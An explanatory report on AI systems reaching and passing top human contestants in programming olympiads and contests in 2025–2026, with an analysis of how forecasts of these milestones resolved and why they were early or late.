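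GenCluster beat the gold cutoff by only about eight points in a single run, so another run could easily have fallen short. The result also depended on the model used. Two other open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, could not reach gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even when allowed unlimited submissions.

Smaller models soon reached gold too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 439.28 on the same olympiad, about one point above the gold line. Its model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses only 3 billion at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an earlier open model that reached gold, has 671 billion.

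### Which parts did the work

In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported how much each of their methods raised a model's score. They started with another NVIDIA model of the same size, which averaged 130 points on the 2025 IOI with a single attempt at each problem. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. Five rounds of GenCorrect, which uses feedback from the grader to improve the programs, then raised it to 468.

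The worked examples were 1.2 million solutions, with the reasoning behind them, written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The small model could learn a lot just by copying them. After fine-tuning, it earned slightly more with one attempt per problem than the 272 points the original model could get by submitting 200 programs per problem.

The 11-point gain probably understates the importance of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is itself a reasoning model, so the small model was probably copying skills learned through reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. NVIDIA's own run was short, at 39 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or about 40,000 attempts. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were modest because the model was already strong and because one pass-or-fail result is a weak signal for a chain of thought that can run to 255,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language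 model reads and writes). When they skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, 30 steps raised its score from 130 to only about 149. At this scale, copying a stronger model was much more effective than trial and error, but it required a stronger model that had already been trained.

GenCorrect works much as a contestant does at the IOI, where the grader reveals the score on each subtask. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the system submits the ten that differ most from one another. In the next round, the model is given several earlier programs with their scores and tries to improve on a subtask it has not fully solved. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the rules allow.

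Feedback explains at most part of the jump from 291 to 468, because the first score is for one attempt per problem and the second is for 50 submissions chosen from up to 1,000 programs. The model scored 360.6 in the first round, before it had any feedback. The other four rounds added 107.6 points, but they also added more programs and submissions. Feedback probably did help, since the final score was slightly higher than the 461 points the model would have earned by submitting 200 independent programs per problem.

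A larger model improved more with the same process. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model was only about 13 points ahead of the small one on single attempts, and it was behind the small one after the first round of GenCorrect, with 343.9 points, but it reached 502 after five rounds. On the problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, where the grader only reveals whether a program passes, both models stopped improving much sooner. The small model's average rose from 8.6 to 9.4 problems solved out of 12.

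OpenAI has not published the amount of computing behind its o1-ioi and o3 results, but NVIDIA's papers allow some rough comparisons. According to Samadi and colleagues, GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens to write 195,000 programs for 39 subtasks, or about 37,000 tokens per program, and as many tokens again to rank them. GenCorrect needed at most 6,000 programs for the whole olympiad. At the large model's average of about 90,000 tokens per program, that is roughly half a billion tokens, although each token takes more computing to produce with a model of that size. Finishing within contest hours still required a data centre. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once for its live run at the 2026 IOI.

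## When did AI reach and pass the best human contestants?

AI developers entered a series of live contests starting in July 2025, and NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI came near the end of that series. Before July 2025, AI's best olympiad result was o3's retrospective run, and independent researchers found that models did badly on the hardest contest problems.

### Independent tests in mid-2025

In June 2025, Zihan Zheng and colleagues released LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of recent contest problems that olympiad medallists had sorted by type. Without external tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones.

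Scores were similarly low on *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab with 235 problems from past World Finals and olympiads. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, solving 25.2% of the ICPC problems and earning full marks on 6.5% of the IOI problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.4% and 5.4%. The benchmark's overall scores, 15.9% for o4-mini and 11.4% for Gemini, are averages of the two percentages.

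The scoring helps explain how such scores can be consistent with a gold medal. Unlike the IOI, the benchmark gave no partial credit, and these figures are for a single attempt. With five attempts, o4-mini's success rate on ICPC problems rose to 43.8%, or about five problems in a 12-problem final. The Huawei researchers also compared models with past medallists, and judged that o4-mini and two others could reach medal level at the ICPC but not at the IOI. They suspected that the difference was partly due to training, because most training problems require a program that reads input and prints output, whereas IOI problems often require functions that the grader calls.

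Newer models do far better on a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues tested several open models on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 83.8%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, scored 66.4%. These overall scores can't be compared with the earlier zero because they don't separate out the hard problems. The ICPC results are a better comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.6% of the 2025 World Finals problems on its first attempt, an average of 8.4 out of 12, when nine were enough for gold. The problems differ from those that o4-mini faced, but that probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 25% and 70%.

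### The live contests of 2025

An OpenAI model finished second in the AtCoder heuristic final in July 2025, behind one human and ahead of the other 11 finalists. OpenAI also sponsored the event. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) describes the match as an exhibition called "Humans vs AI". The AI worked for ten hours without human help, and The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes a close contest in which the lead changed several times. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook the AI near the end. He scored about 1.81 trillion points to its 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5% (Government Technology, *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, 2025). That percentage is a poor measure of how close the match was, because each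 heuristic problem has its own scoring formula.

A month later, an OpenAI system entered the online track of the 2025 IOI, with the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It scored at gold level and finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). The previous year, o1-ioi had placed in the 49th percentile.

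OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, while the winning human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. The AI received the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). According to the OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth was correct on the hardest. He said that GPT-5, which was already public, produced the 11 correct solutions, matching the human champions' total, while an experimental model solved the last problem and chose all the submissions.

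An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the same finals. It worked remotely and started ten minutes after the teams, according to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025). It had eight solutions within 45 minutes. In the standings kept by CPHOF, the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University also solved ten problems. Gemini's 677 penalty minutes would have placed it second, ahead of Tokyo with 1,116.

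Gemini's solutions included Problem C, which no university team solved in five hours. In the problem, a network of ducts feeds a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program must find the settings that fill all the reservoirs fastest. There are infinitely many settings, so a program cannot try them all. Gemini gave each reservoir a numerical priority. Once the priorities are fixed, dynamic programming (building up an answer from the answers to smaller problems) finds the best settings. The minimax theorem then reduces the original problem to finding the priorities that constrain the flow most. Because the results form a bowl shape as the priorities vary, Gemini could find the lowest point with nested ternary searches, which repeatedly discard a third of the remaining range. Each of these techniques is standard, but the solution required the idea of combining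 them.

All the live evidence about the World Finals in this report comes from that one contest. The next finals were scheduled for 15–20 November 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*.

### From an open contest to the world's best

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, became the first AI to win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest. The contest lasted four hours and had 804 participants, who had to plan upgrades to machines that produce apples, machines that produce those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent combined two public models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It made no submissions for the first two hours, then went straight to the top of the provisional standings.

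Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading ALE-Agent's logs, he said the insight he had in mind never appeared. The system had tried a huge number of variations and found a search method he had not anticipated. He still thought people reasoned more accurately, but he called the amount of trial and error an advantage humans lack.

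ALE-Agent won a heuristic programming contest, but its overall performance was below that of the best humans. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from all of its contests, which ranked 66th among active users.

In July 2026 OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals and won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak said the AI "completely demolished human competitors" over the two days. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

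OpenAI's system did not compete in the algorithm division in 2025, because its models were not good enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that in 2026 it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Based on the point values, the best human must have solved problems A, B and D. No human solved C or E, and the AI solved C in under an hour.

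Problems D and E were much harder for the AI. After two hours it had failed several times on both, and it took about three hours to solve D. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that these two were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. He also said the company could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

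The IOI followed in August, with 375 participants (Zhong, *IOI 2026*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score of any contestant, 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). NVIDIA's system attempted the problems before their public release and scored 535.4.

Ficek and colleagues later ran their standard method five more times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live result was not just luck. The lowest score, however, was slightly below Xu's. NVIDIA's system was probably better than the best student on these problems, but not by enough to win every time.

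| Contest | Time | AI entrant | AI result | Best human result | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI | 2nd, 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points | Exhibition match at AtCoder's final |
| IOI, August 2025 | 2 × 5 hours | OpenAI | Behind 5 of 330 humans | 1st | Separate online track |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 problems | Official judge tested the programs |
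| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 5 hours | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 problems | Remote run under ICPC guidance |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 4 hours | Sakana AI | 1st | 2nd | Regular contest, by special permission |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd | Exhibition match at AtCoder's final |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | 7 hours | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Exhibition match at AtCoder's final |
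| IOI, August 2026 | 2 × 5 hours | NVIDIA | 535.4 points | 498.27 points | None from the IOI |

### How fair were the comparisons?

The AI systems had far more computing power than the contestants. An AI system can attempt every problem at once and write hundreds of programs for each, while a person works on one problem at a time. Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on its win, which took 4,773 calls to the two models, or about 20 a minute. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors at once over two five-hour sessions, or at most 7,600 processor-hours. OpenAI and Google announced their results without giving a cost.

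Ficek and colleagues accept that their result compares systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. The cost of those resources is irrelevant to whether AI can solve the problems in time, but it matters a great deal for predicting how widely people will use that ability. Even with extra processors, NVIDIA had to compress its model to produce enough programs before the end of each session. This made the model 3.7 times faster, but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad from 59.4% to 52.8%.

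By October 2026, the computing objection was much weaker. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tested commercial models on 18 problems from three olympiads, including the 2026 one. Each model worked in a standard coding agent without internet access and produced one final program per problem. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. Gemini averaged $5.31 and about 24 minutes per problem, and GPT-6 Astra averaged $6.50 and about 32 minutes. At those prices, a whole olympiad costs less than $40. The tests were run after the olympiads, but the models had finished training before the 2026 problems came out. A perfect score on that year's problems is 600 points, about 100 more than Xu's.

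A person who takes an hour to write one program can't make much use of the 50 submissions that the IOI allows, but NVIDIA's method relied on them for feedback. In the Vals AI test, the models could run the sample cases and their own tests, but they received no scores until they had finished. Two still got everything right, so the best models no longer need the extra submissions.

In the other contests, wrong attempts did not change who won. OpenAI's eight rejected programs at the ICPC would have added 160 penalty minutes, but penalties only break ties, and no team solved as many problems as OpenAI did. At the AtCoder algorithm final, OpenAI was 4,000 points ahead. Because of these leads, neither win depended on how quickly the AI finished the easy problems. Gemini's second place at the ICPC did depend on speed, because it solved the same number of problems as two of the teams.

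In the heuristic finals, AtCoder made everyone wait five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours. That limits how much an entrant can learn from the judge, but not how many programs an AI can test on its own. Human stamina also mattered. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now says former OpenAI employee* quotes Dębiak saying after the 2025 final that he had slept for ten hours in three days and was "barely alive". In 2026, AtCoder accepted no submissions between ten at night and eight in the morning, so people could sleep without missing a chance to submit. OpenAI won that year by a larger margin than it had lost by in 2025, if Dębiak's estimate is roughly right.

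Outside supervision was more limited than the word "gold" suggests. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but Lin and Cheng note that its review did not cover the system, the process or the model. The IOI did not supervise NVIDIA's run at all. Readers therefore have to trust the companies that nobody helped the AI, which seems reasonable. Google had expert contestants as advisers, including Petr Mitrichev, but there is no sign that they took part in the run, and eight solutions in 45 minutes would be remarkably fast for people. The later tests of commercial models make secret human help even less plausible.

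An AI company that sponsors a contest could in principle influence the choice of problems or the rules for the match. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals it entered, and NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* (2026) lists Google Cloud and Google DeepMind among the ICPC's global sponsors. There is little sign of such influence at AtCoder. OpenAI lost in 2025, the organisers tried to help the humans in 2026, and they offered 600,000 yen to any contestant who finished first and beat the AI. Hidden tests also leave little room for favouritism in the scoring.

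A company's freedom to choose its contests probably distorts the record more. OpenAI entered the algorithm division only once its models were strong enough, and no developer has to announce a run that went badly, so announced results overrepresent successes. Sakana AI is an exception because it published ALE-Agent's full history, including all the contests it did not win. This selection can make AI look more consistent than it is, but it doesn't account for a win against an invited field in a contest announced beforehand, such as the two in July 2026.

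### Dates for a medal, a win and the top rating

AI reached gold level in a live IOI in August 2025 and in a live ICPC final the following month. If retrospective runs count, the date is no later than February 2025, when OpenAI published o3's gold-level score on the 2024 IOI.

The date of the first win depends on the opponents, but July 2026 is the best date for beating the best humans, because AtCoder had invited 12 of the world's strongest contestants to each division. An AI first outscored every university team on 4 September 2025, won an open heuristic contest that December, and outscored every school student at an IOI in August 2026. These results are weaker evidence because students are not the strongest contestants and one open contest is a noisy test.

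OpenAI won both divisions, and in the algorithm division it scored nearly twice as many points as the runner-up. A narrow win in one division would have been weak evidence that it was better than the finalists, because an entrant competing against 12 equally skilled finalists would come first about one time in 13 by chance.

It is harder to tell when a model reaches the top human rating, because models have only estimated ratings on Codeforces. In February 2026 Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, over 700 points above o3 but 554 below Korotkevich's rating of 4009. By the Elo formula, Gemini would finish ahead of someone rated 4009 in about one round out of 25.

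Estimated ratings also become less informative once a model wins every contest. Quan and colleagues' method ignores the margin of victory, so a model that beats 12 equally rated humans is rated about 417 points above them, whether it wins the contest by one point or by 4,000. It would need to keep winning against bigger fields to show a larger lead.

The live results give a better idea of the date. If Minaiev was right, OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the AtCoder problems in January 2026. By July it was far ahead of the finalists. So AI probably overtook the highest-rated humans at algorithm problems in the first half of 2026, though no official rating shows this.

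## How did the early questions resolve, and why were the forecasts wrong?

AI earned an IOI gold medal earlier than forecasters expected, but they were right that no AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024. Some other questions stayed open long after AI had passed the level they describe. The table gives a late forecast and the outcome for the main questions opened before September 2024, plus a follow-up market on IOI gold.

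| Question | Forecasters | Late forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first IOI gold (Metaculus) | 41 | 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| IOI gold before 2025 (Manifold) | 245 | Below 10% in November 2024 | No |
| IOI gold before 2026 (Manifold) | 27 | 87% | Yes |
| AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 (Metaculus) | 489 | 0.8% | No |
| Date of 80% on competition-level APPS problems (Metaculus) | 143 | 27 October 2027 | Still open in 2026 |
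| Best score on introductory APPS problems, two separate years (Metaculus) | 6 and 7 | 11.9% and 42.5% | 7.08% and 54.5% |

### Gold, 298 days early

Metaculus resolved its IOI question to 3 February 2025 because o3 achieved a gold-level score on the 2024 problems. That date was 298 days before the forecasters' median and 26 days before the middle half of their combined forecast, which began on 1 March 2025. Falling before that range is a modest miss by itself, since a quarter of results would do so even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

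But this was the crowd's last forecast, made weeks after OpenAI announced o3 in December with a Codeforces rating of 2727. The forecasters still gave even odds that the wait would last almost ten months or longer. Some of them had probably not updated their old answers.

Manifold's market on gold before 2025 had already resolved NO on 1 January, 33 days before the date that Metaculus chose, so anyone who had stayed below 10% since November got a Brier score under 0.01. If OpenAI had tested o3 on the olympiad and published the result five weeks sooner, the same forecast would have scored more than 0.81. One trader who bought "yes" in November and early December had hoped that outsiders would get access to o3 in time to test it. When that didn't happen, the trader sold, but was still happy to have bought at such a low price.

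Some of these questions received little attention, including the follow-up market on gold before 2026. Manifold settled it on 18 April 2025, 74 days after Metaculus' date. The trader who posted a link to OpenAI's paper was disappointed that apparently nobody on the site had noticed it. Earlier, when 17 people had traded, the price on Manifold was 87%, while Metaculus' last forecast implied a chance of only a little over 50% under the same rules and deadline.

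### Did o3's score meet the rules?

A trader copied Metaculus' full rules into the discussion on Manifold. The rules allowed the AI five hours for each set of three problems and required it to be "reasonably verifiable" that the AI had not seen the problems beforehand, for example by not using any data uploaded after the contest.

o3's result clearly met two of the other conditions. The 2024 olympiad was still the latest one in February 2025, and o3 kept to 50 submissions per problem. It didn't need the feedback that contestants get between submissions.

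The run was retrospective. The wording requires only that an AI "competes well enough on an IOI test", though at least one trader had assumed that the AI would have to take part in the September contest itself.

Whether o3 met the time limit is less clear. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives o1-ioi's time as ten hours but gives no time for o3, saying only that OpenAI "strictly adhered to the official IOI rules". All 1,024 attempts at a problem were independent, so with enough processors they would take only as long as the slowest one. OpenAI also reports that o3 was fast compared with people on Codeforces problems. o3 probably stayed within five hours, but this is a guess because OpenAI did not describe the hardware.

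The training data is the hardest part to judge. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad had newer training data than the one OpenAI tested on Codeforces. If its training cut-off came before the olympiad, as OpenAI says, it wasn't trained on anything uploaded after the contest.

However, OpenAI does not give the date of the cut-off. For o1's Codeforces tests, it says the cut-off covers both the initial training and reinforcement learning, but it does not repeat this for o3 at the olympiad. Nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

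Retrospective runs also let developers see the scores before deciding what to report. OpenAI could have tried several ways of choosing the 50 programs and published the best result. When Samadi and colleagues compared selection methods for a different model on the 2025 problems, the scores ranged from 277 to 447, a difference large enough to change a medal result. There is no sign that OpenAI chose its method this way. Its rule looks too crude to be the result of a long search, and o3 finished about 36 points above the gold threshold.

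Metaculus was probably right to accept the result. The rules required conditions like a contestant's but did not require a supervisor, and by OpenAI's account, its model met nearly all of those conditions. The main weakness is that the evidence depends on OpenAI's description of its own unreleased model. A stricter reading of "reasonably verifiable" would have justified waiting.

Waiting for a live run would have made the date about six months later. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system reached gold level live in August 2025. The median forecast was three to four months later than that, and the result falls well inside the middle half of the forecast. The forecast therefore looks fairly good if only live runs count, but it was late by most of a year if the o3 run counts.

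### Codeforces and the neglected benchmarks

RyanBeck's question about a Codeforces win in 2024 resolved No. The final forecast of 0.8%, from the last days of the year, has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.008², or 0.000064. A constant forecast of 7%, roughly the highest the community's average could have been, would have scored 0.0049. That is still much better than the 0.207 Metaculus has cited for its yes-or-no questions about AI, which is not far below the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Codeforces also restricted the use of AI in rated rounds that year, which made a win somewhat less likely.

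In 2026 Metaculus still listed the oldest question, on solving 80% of APPS's competition-level problems on the first try, as open. The median forecast was 5 April 2027 in mid-2025 (140 forecasters), 26 May 2027 in October 2025 (141), and 27 October 2027 in 2026 (143). The expected date moved almost seven months later even though an AI solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals during that period.

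This makes no sense as a forecast of ability, because the question depends on APPS, a 2021 benchmark that few laboratories still report, so there may be no new result to settle it. Wizwand, a site that collects published benchmark scores, lists 38% as the best first-try score on APPS's competition-level problems. Yet five commercial models scored above 90% on olympiad problems in Vals AI's ranking of 19 November 2026, with one final program per problem.

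A current model would very probably score above 80% on APPS if someone ran the test. The score would be hard to interpret, though, because the problems and many solutions have been public for years. The forecasters are now mostly predicting when someone will run the test, and only three new people joined them after mid-2025.

Forecasts for the introductory APPS problems erred in both directions. In a question opened in August 2022, Metaculus collected a separate forecast for each year up to 2025. The median forecast for one of the earlier years was too high, at 11.9% compared with a best published result of 7.08%. For a later year, the median was 42.5% and the result was 54.5%. Both results fell just inside the middle half of the forecasts, and only six people had answered for the first of these years and seven for the second, so neither error means much. The question closed in September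 2025 with the remaining years still unresolved.

Manifold's market on the CodeContests dataset was even more neglected. When it had nine traders, 2025 was priced as the most likely year for a 90% solve rate, at 36%, but years that had already ended still accounted for 17%. One trader had remarked that the option "before 2023" looked like free money, but apparently hardly anyone made the trade.

### The same error in mathematics

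Forecasts about mathematics are a useful comparison, because mathematics had no AlphaCode to extrapolate from. In Matthew_Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), 76 people forecast the top score on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems. Their final community prediction was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the best scores were already public by the day the question closed, when that prediction was recorded. Earlier forecasts were much worse. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pointed to an analysis of forecasts on another site, Hypermind, which found that a year's progress on MATH had been far faster than predicted.

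The best-documented forecasts concern the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where students write proofs for six problems and about the top 8% win gold. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, exchanged probabilities in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records them. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem below 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

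Christiano's main reason was that the hardest IMO problems, especially those that fit no standard type, seemed very hard for machines. He thought a gold medal was more likely than solving the hardest problem, because a lucky year might contain several problems that a program could grind through, and there would be four chances. He admitted that he had never worked on automated theorem proving and had practically no trend to extrapolate. When a commenter suggested that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet.

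OpenAI and Google both reached gold level at the IMO in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet. Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, which by Christiano's accounting earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit. Christiano would have earned an eighth of a bit if no AI had won. If the probabilities are taken as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned. Early traders on Manifold did better than both, at least for a while. One commenter had bet the price down from 58% to 40%, calling it "a steal on the merits".

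A forecast made just before the contest still underestimated language models, which won the gold medals. The research group Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, and a 5% chance that one would show real creativity or solve one of the two hardest problems. It gave AlphaProof, a specialised Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result.

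Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this was less surprising than it looked, because models available in March 2025 already had much of the ability needed for hard proof problems and required only small improvements to use it. That may well be right. Epoch AI's analyst had written much the same thing in the spring, but still hadn't given gold a high probability.

The wording of questions mattered in mathematics too. The original IMO challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast fail even if the technology existed, and he forecast the capability instead. Metaculus kept the condition in its question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021), which therefore stayed open after July 2025. The median of its 284 forecasters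 was then April 2026, and by the end of the year the median had moved to August 2026.

### Why the forecasts were late

Extrapolation from AlphaCode explains the longest forecasts but not the IOI one. A straight line from AlphaCode's rating of 1300 to the 1900 claimed for AlphaCode 2 would have reached about 2230 in December 2024, 500 points below o3. The same line reaches o3's level in mid-2026, or in about 2030 if it is drawn using the lower estimate of 1600 for AlphaCode 2. Metaculus' median for the IOI question was November 2025, which is earlier than both dates, so the forecasters had allowed for some acceleration but too little.

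The claim that GPT-4 showed a plateau lowered the forecast less than the discussion on Manifold suggests. A trader cited it as a definite reason to bet against gold, but the price was still about 40% some time afterwards. That figure comes from a trading bot built on GPT-4 itself, which estimated a slightly higher probability and bet "yes". The price did not fall below 10% until November 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced o1.

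By then OpenAI had reported that o1-ioi could score above the gold medal threshold with 10,000 submissions per problem. Traders dismissed results like this because the IOI allows only 50, but the model could evidently already write the necessary programs. That autumn another trader thought that AI funding was "stalling if not collapsing". A market price under 10% was not absurd with only weeks left, but GPT-4 does not explain it.

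The biggest error was probably failing to foresee how much reinforcement learning would improve language models. In 2025, OpenAI won gold medals in mathematics and programming within weeks of each other, both with general-purpose reasoning models. Commenters on Christiano's post had largely discussed specialised methods, such as programs that solve systems of polynomials or convert geometry into algebra. They argued in detail over which kinds of problem these methods could solve, which turned out not to matter much. In programming, o3 also reached gold level without the hand-built selection procedure that o1-ioi had relied on.

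It would be unfair to expect forecasters in 2022 to have known this. A Codeforces commenter had described the basic idea, but nobody had shown that it could produce an olympiad medallist. Forecasters could still have allowed for methods that didn't exist yet, and there was some evidence that they should. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions.

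An informed forecaster in 2023 could therefore have moved any predicted date for a benchmark or contest somewhat earlier. This correction would have been rough, because many of Prieto's questions had short horizons, and it would have worsened the first of the two APPS errors.

The small number of forecasters is a less convincing explanation. Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on questions with 25 to 100 forecasters, and the IOI question had 41. The markets with seven or nine traders fall below that range, but they were mostly stale, and their errors weren't all in one direction.

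There is also little evidence that financial incentives would have improved the forecasts. The tournament offered prizes, yet its average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical or date answers. AI questions may be harder, so this doesn't prove that prizes are useless. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu bet money that progress would be slow, and they conceded within two years.

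Incentives affect whether anyone corrects a bad price. The commenter who bet down the IMO market complained that the money would be locked up for years, and another replied that traders can earn more on questions that resolve sooner. This helps explain why some markets are neglected, but having money locked up gives traders no particular reason to expect slow progress.

Forecasters also had to guess what a few companies would decide to attempt. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* traces OpenAI's IMO result to a three-person team that took up the problem only a few months before the contest. No benchmark trend could have revealed that decision in 2022. This uncertainty is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates, though not in itself a reason to forecast late ones, because a company can lose interest in a problem as easily as take one up,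 as the laboratories seem to have done with APPS.

Once reasoning models existed, one-year forecasts became much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey from around the time of o3's announcement. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the best score at the time was about 0.6. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the median forecast of 88% was too high, as the result was 80.9%.

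## Did forecasters expect too much after o3?

Forecasters who had underestimated the pace of progress before o1 and o3 overestimated it afterwards, at least at the very top of competitive programming. In early 2025, OpenAI executives and many traders on Manifold thought an AI could become the highest-rated programmer in the world by the end of the year. AI probably overtook the best humans in the first half of 2026, and no model has held the official top rating. These forecasts were wrong by months, while contestants who predicted a 20-year wait in 2022 were wrong by well over a decade.

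### A date from OpenAI

On 3 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of competitive programming that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". He was speaking at an event with students, recorded in the University of Tokyo's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025). He said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked around millionth in the world, a later model in the top 10,000, and o3 175th, and that an internal model was now around 50th. The Rundown AI's *DeepMind's AI math genius* preserved his uncertainty, reporting that the model "could" reach first place.

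Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, sounded more confident in a podcast the next month. According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025), he thought AI would become better than people in 2025, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark". His reason was that o3's successors were already better while still in training. He also placed o1 at roughly 1,000th, ten times higher than Altman did, so neither man's ranks should be taken as exact.

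The podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) overstated Weil's forecast by saying that coding would be "fully automated THIS YEAR". When the host asked about a prediction that 99% of functional code would be automated by 2027, Weil answered that he expected it sooner, but he named 2025 only for the contest benchmark.

Describing progress by rank, from 175th to 50th to first, also made the remaining distance look small, because ranks don't show how far apart the ratings at the top are. On a Codeforces leaderboard from some time after July 2025, the user Benq was first with 3792 and the tenth-placed user had 3376. By the Elo formula, the tenth-placed user would finish ahead of Benq in about one round out of 12, and someone in 50th place would do so even less often.

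Recent progress had been very fast, though. o1 had a rating of 1673 when OpenAI announced it on 12 September 2024, and 99 days later OpenAI announced o3, which had a rating of 2727. At that pace, a model would have passed 3985, the highest human rating at the end of 2024, in April 2025. Even at a third of that pace, a model would have passed it in December 2025.

Progress slowed far more than that. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 3455 in February 2026, 728 points above o3. That gain took about 14 months, roughly a sixth of the earlier pace. The comparison is rough because the two companies tested their models differently and because it uses announcement dates. OpenAI may have spent much longer than 99 days on the improvements between o1 and o3.

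### Guesses from contestants

Contestants disagreed far more than OpenAI's executives did. In a Codeforces thread from September 2024, di_z assumed that AI would reach a rating of 4000 and beat Gennady Korotkevich "in the near future". Korotkevich was more sceptical. In an interview on 19 September 2024, a week after o1's announcement, he said that AI was "still quite a long way off" solving extremely hard problems such as those in that year's final (omikad's translation). OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals less than a year later. That is sooner than most people would take "a long way off" to mean, but he gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast.

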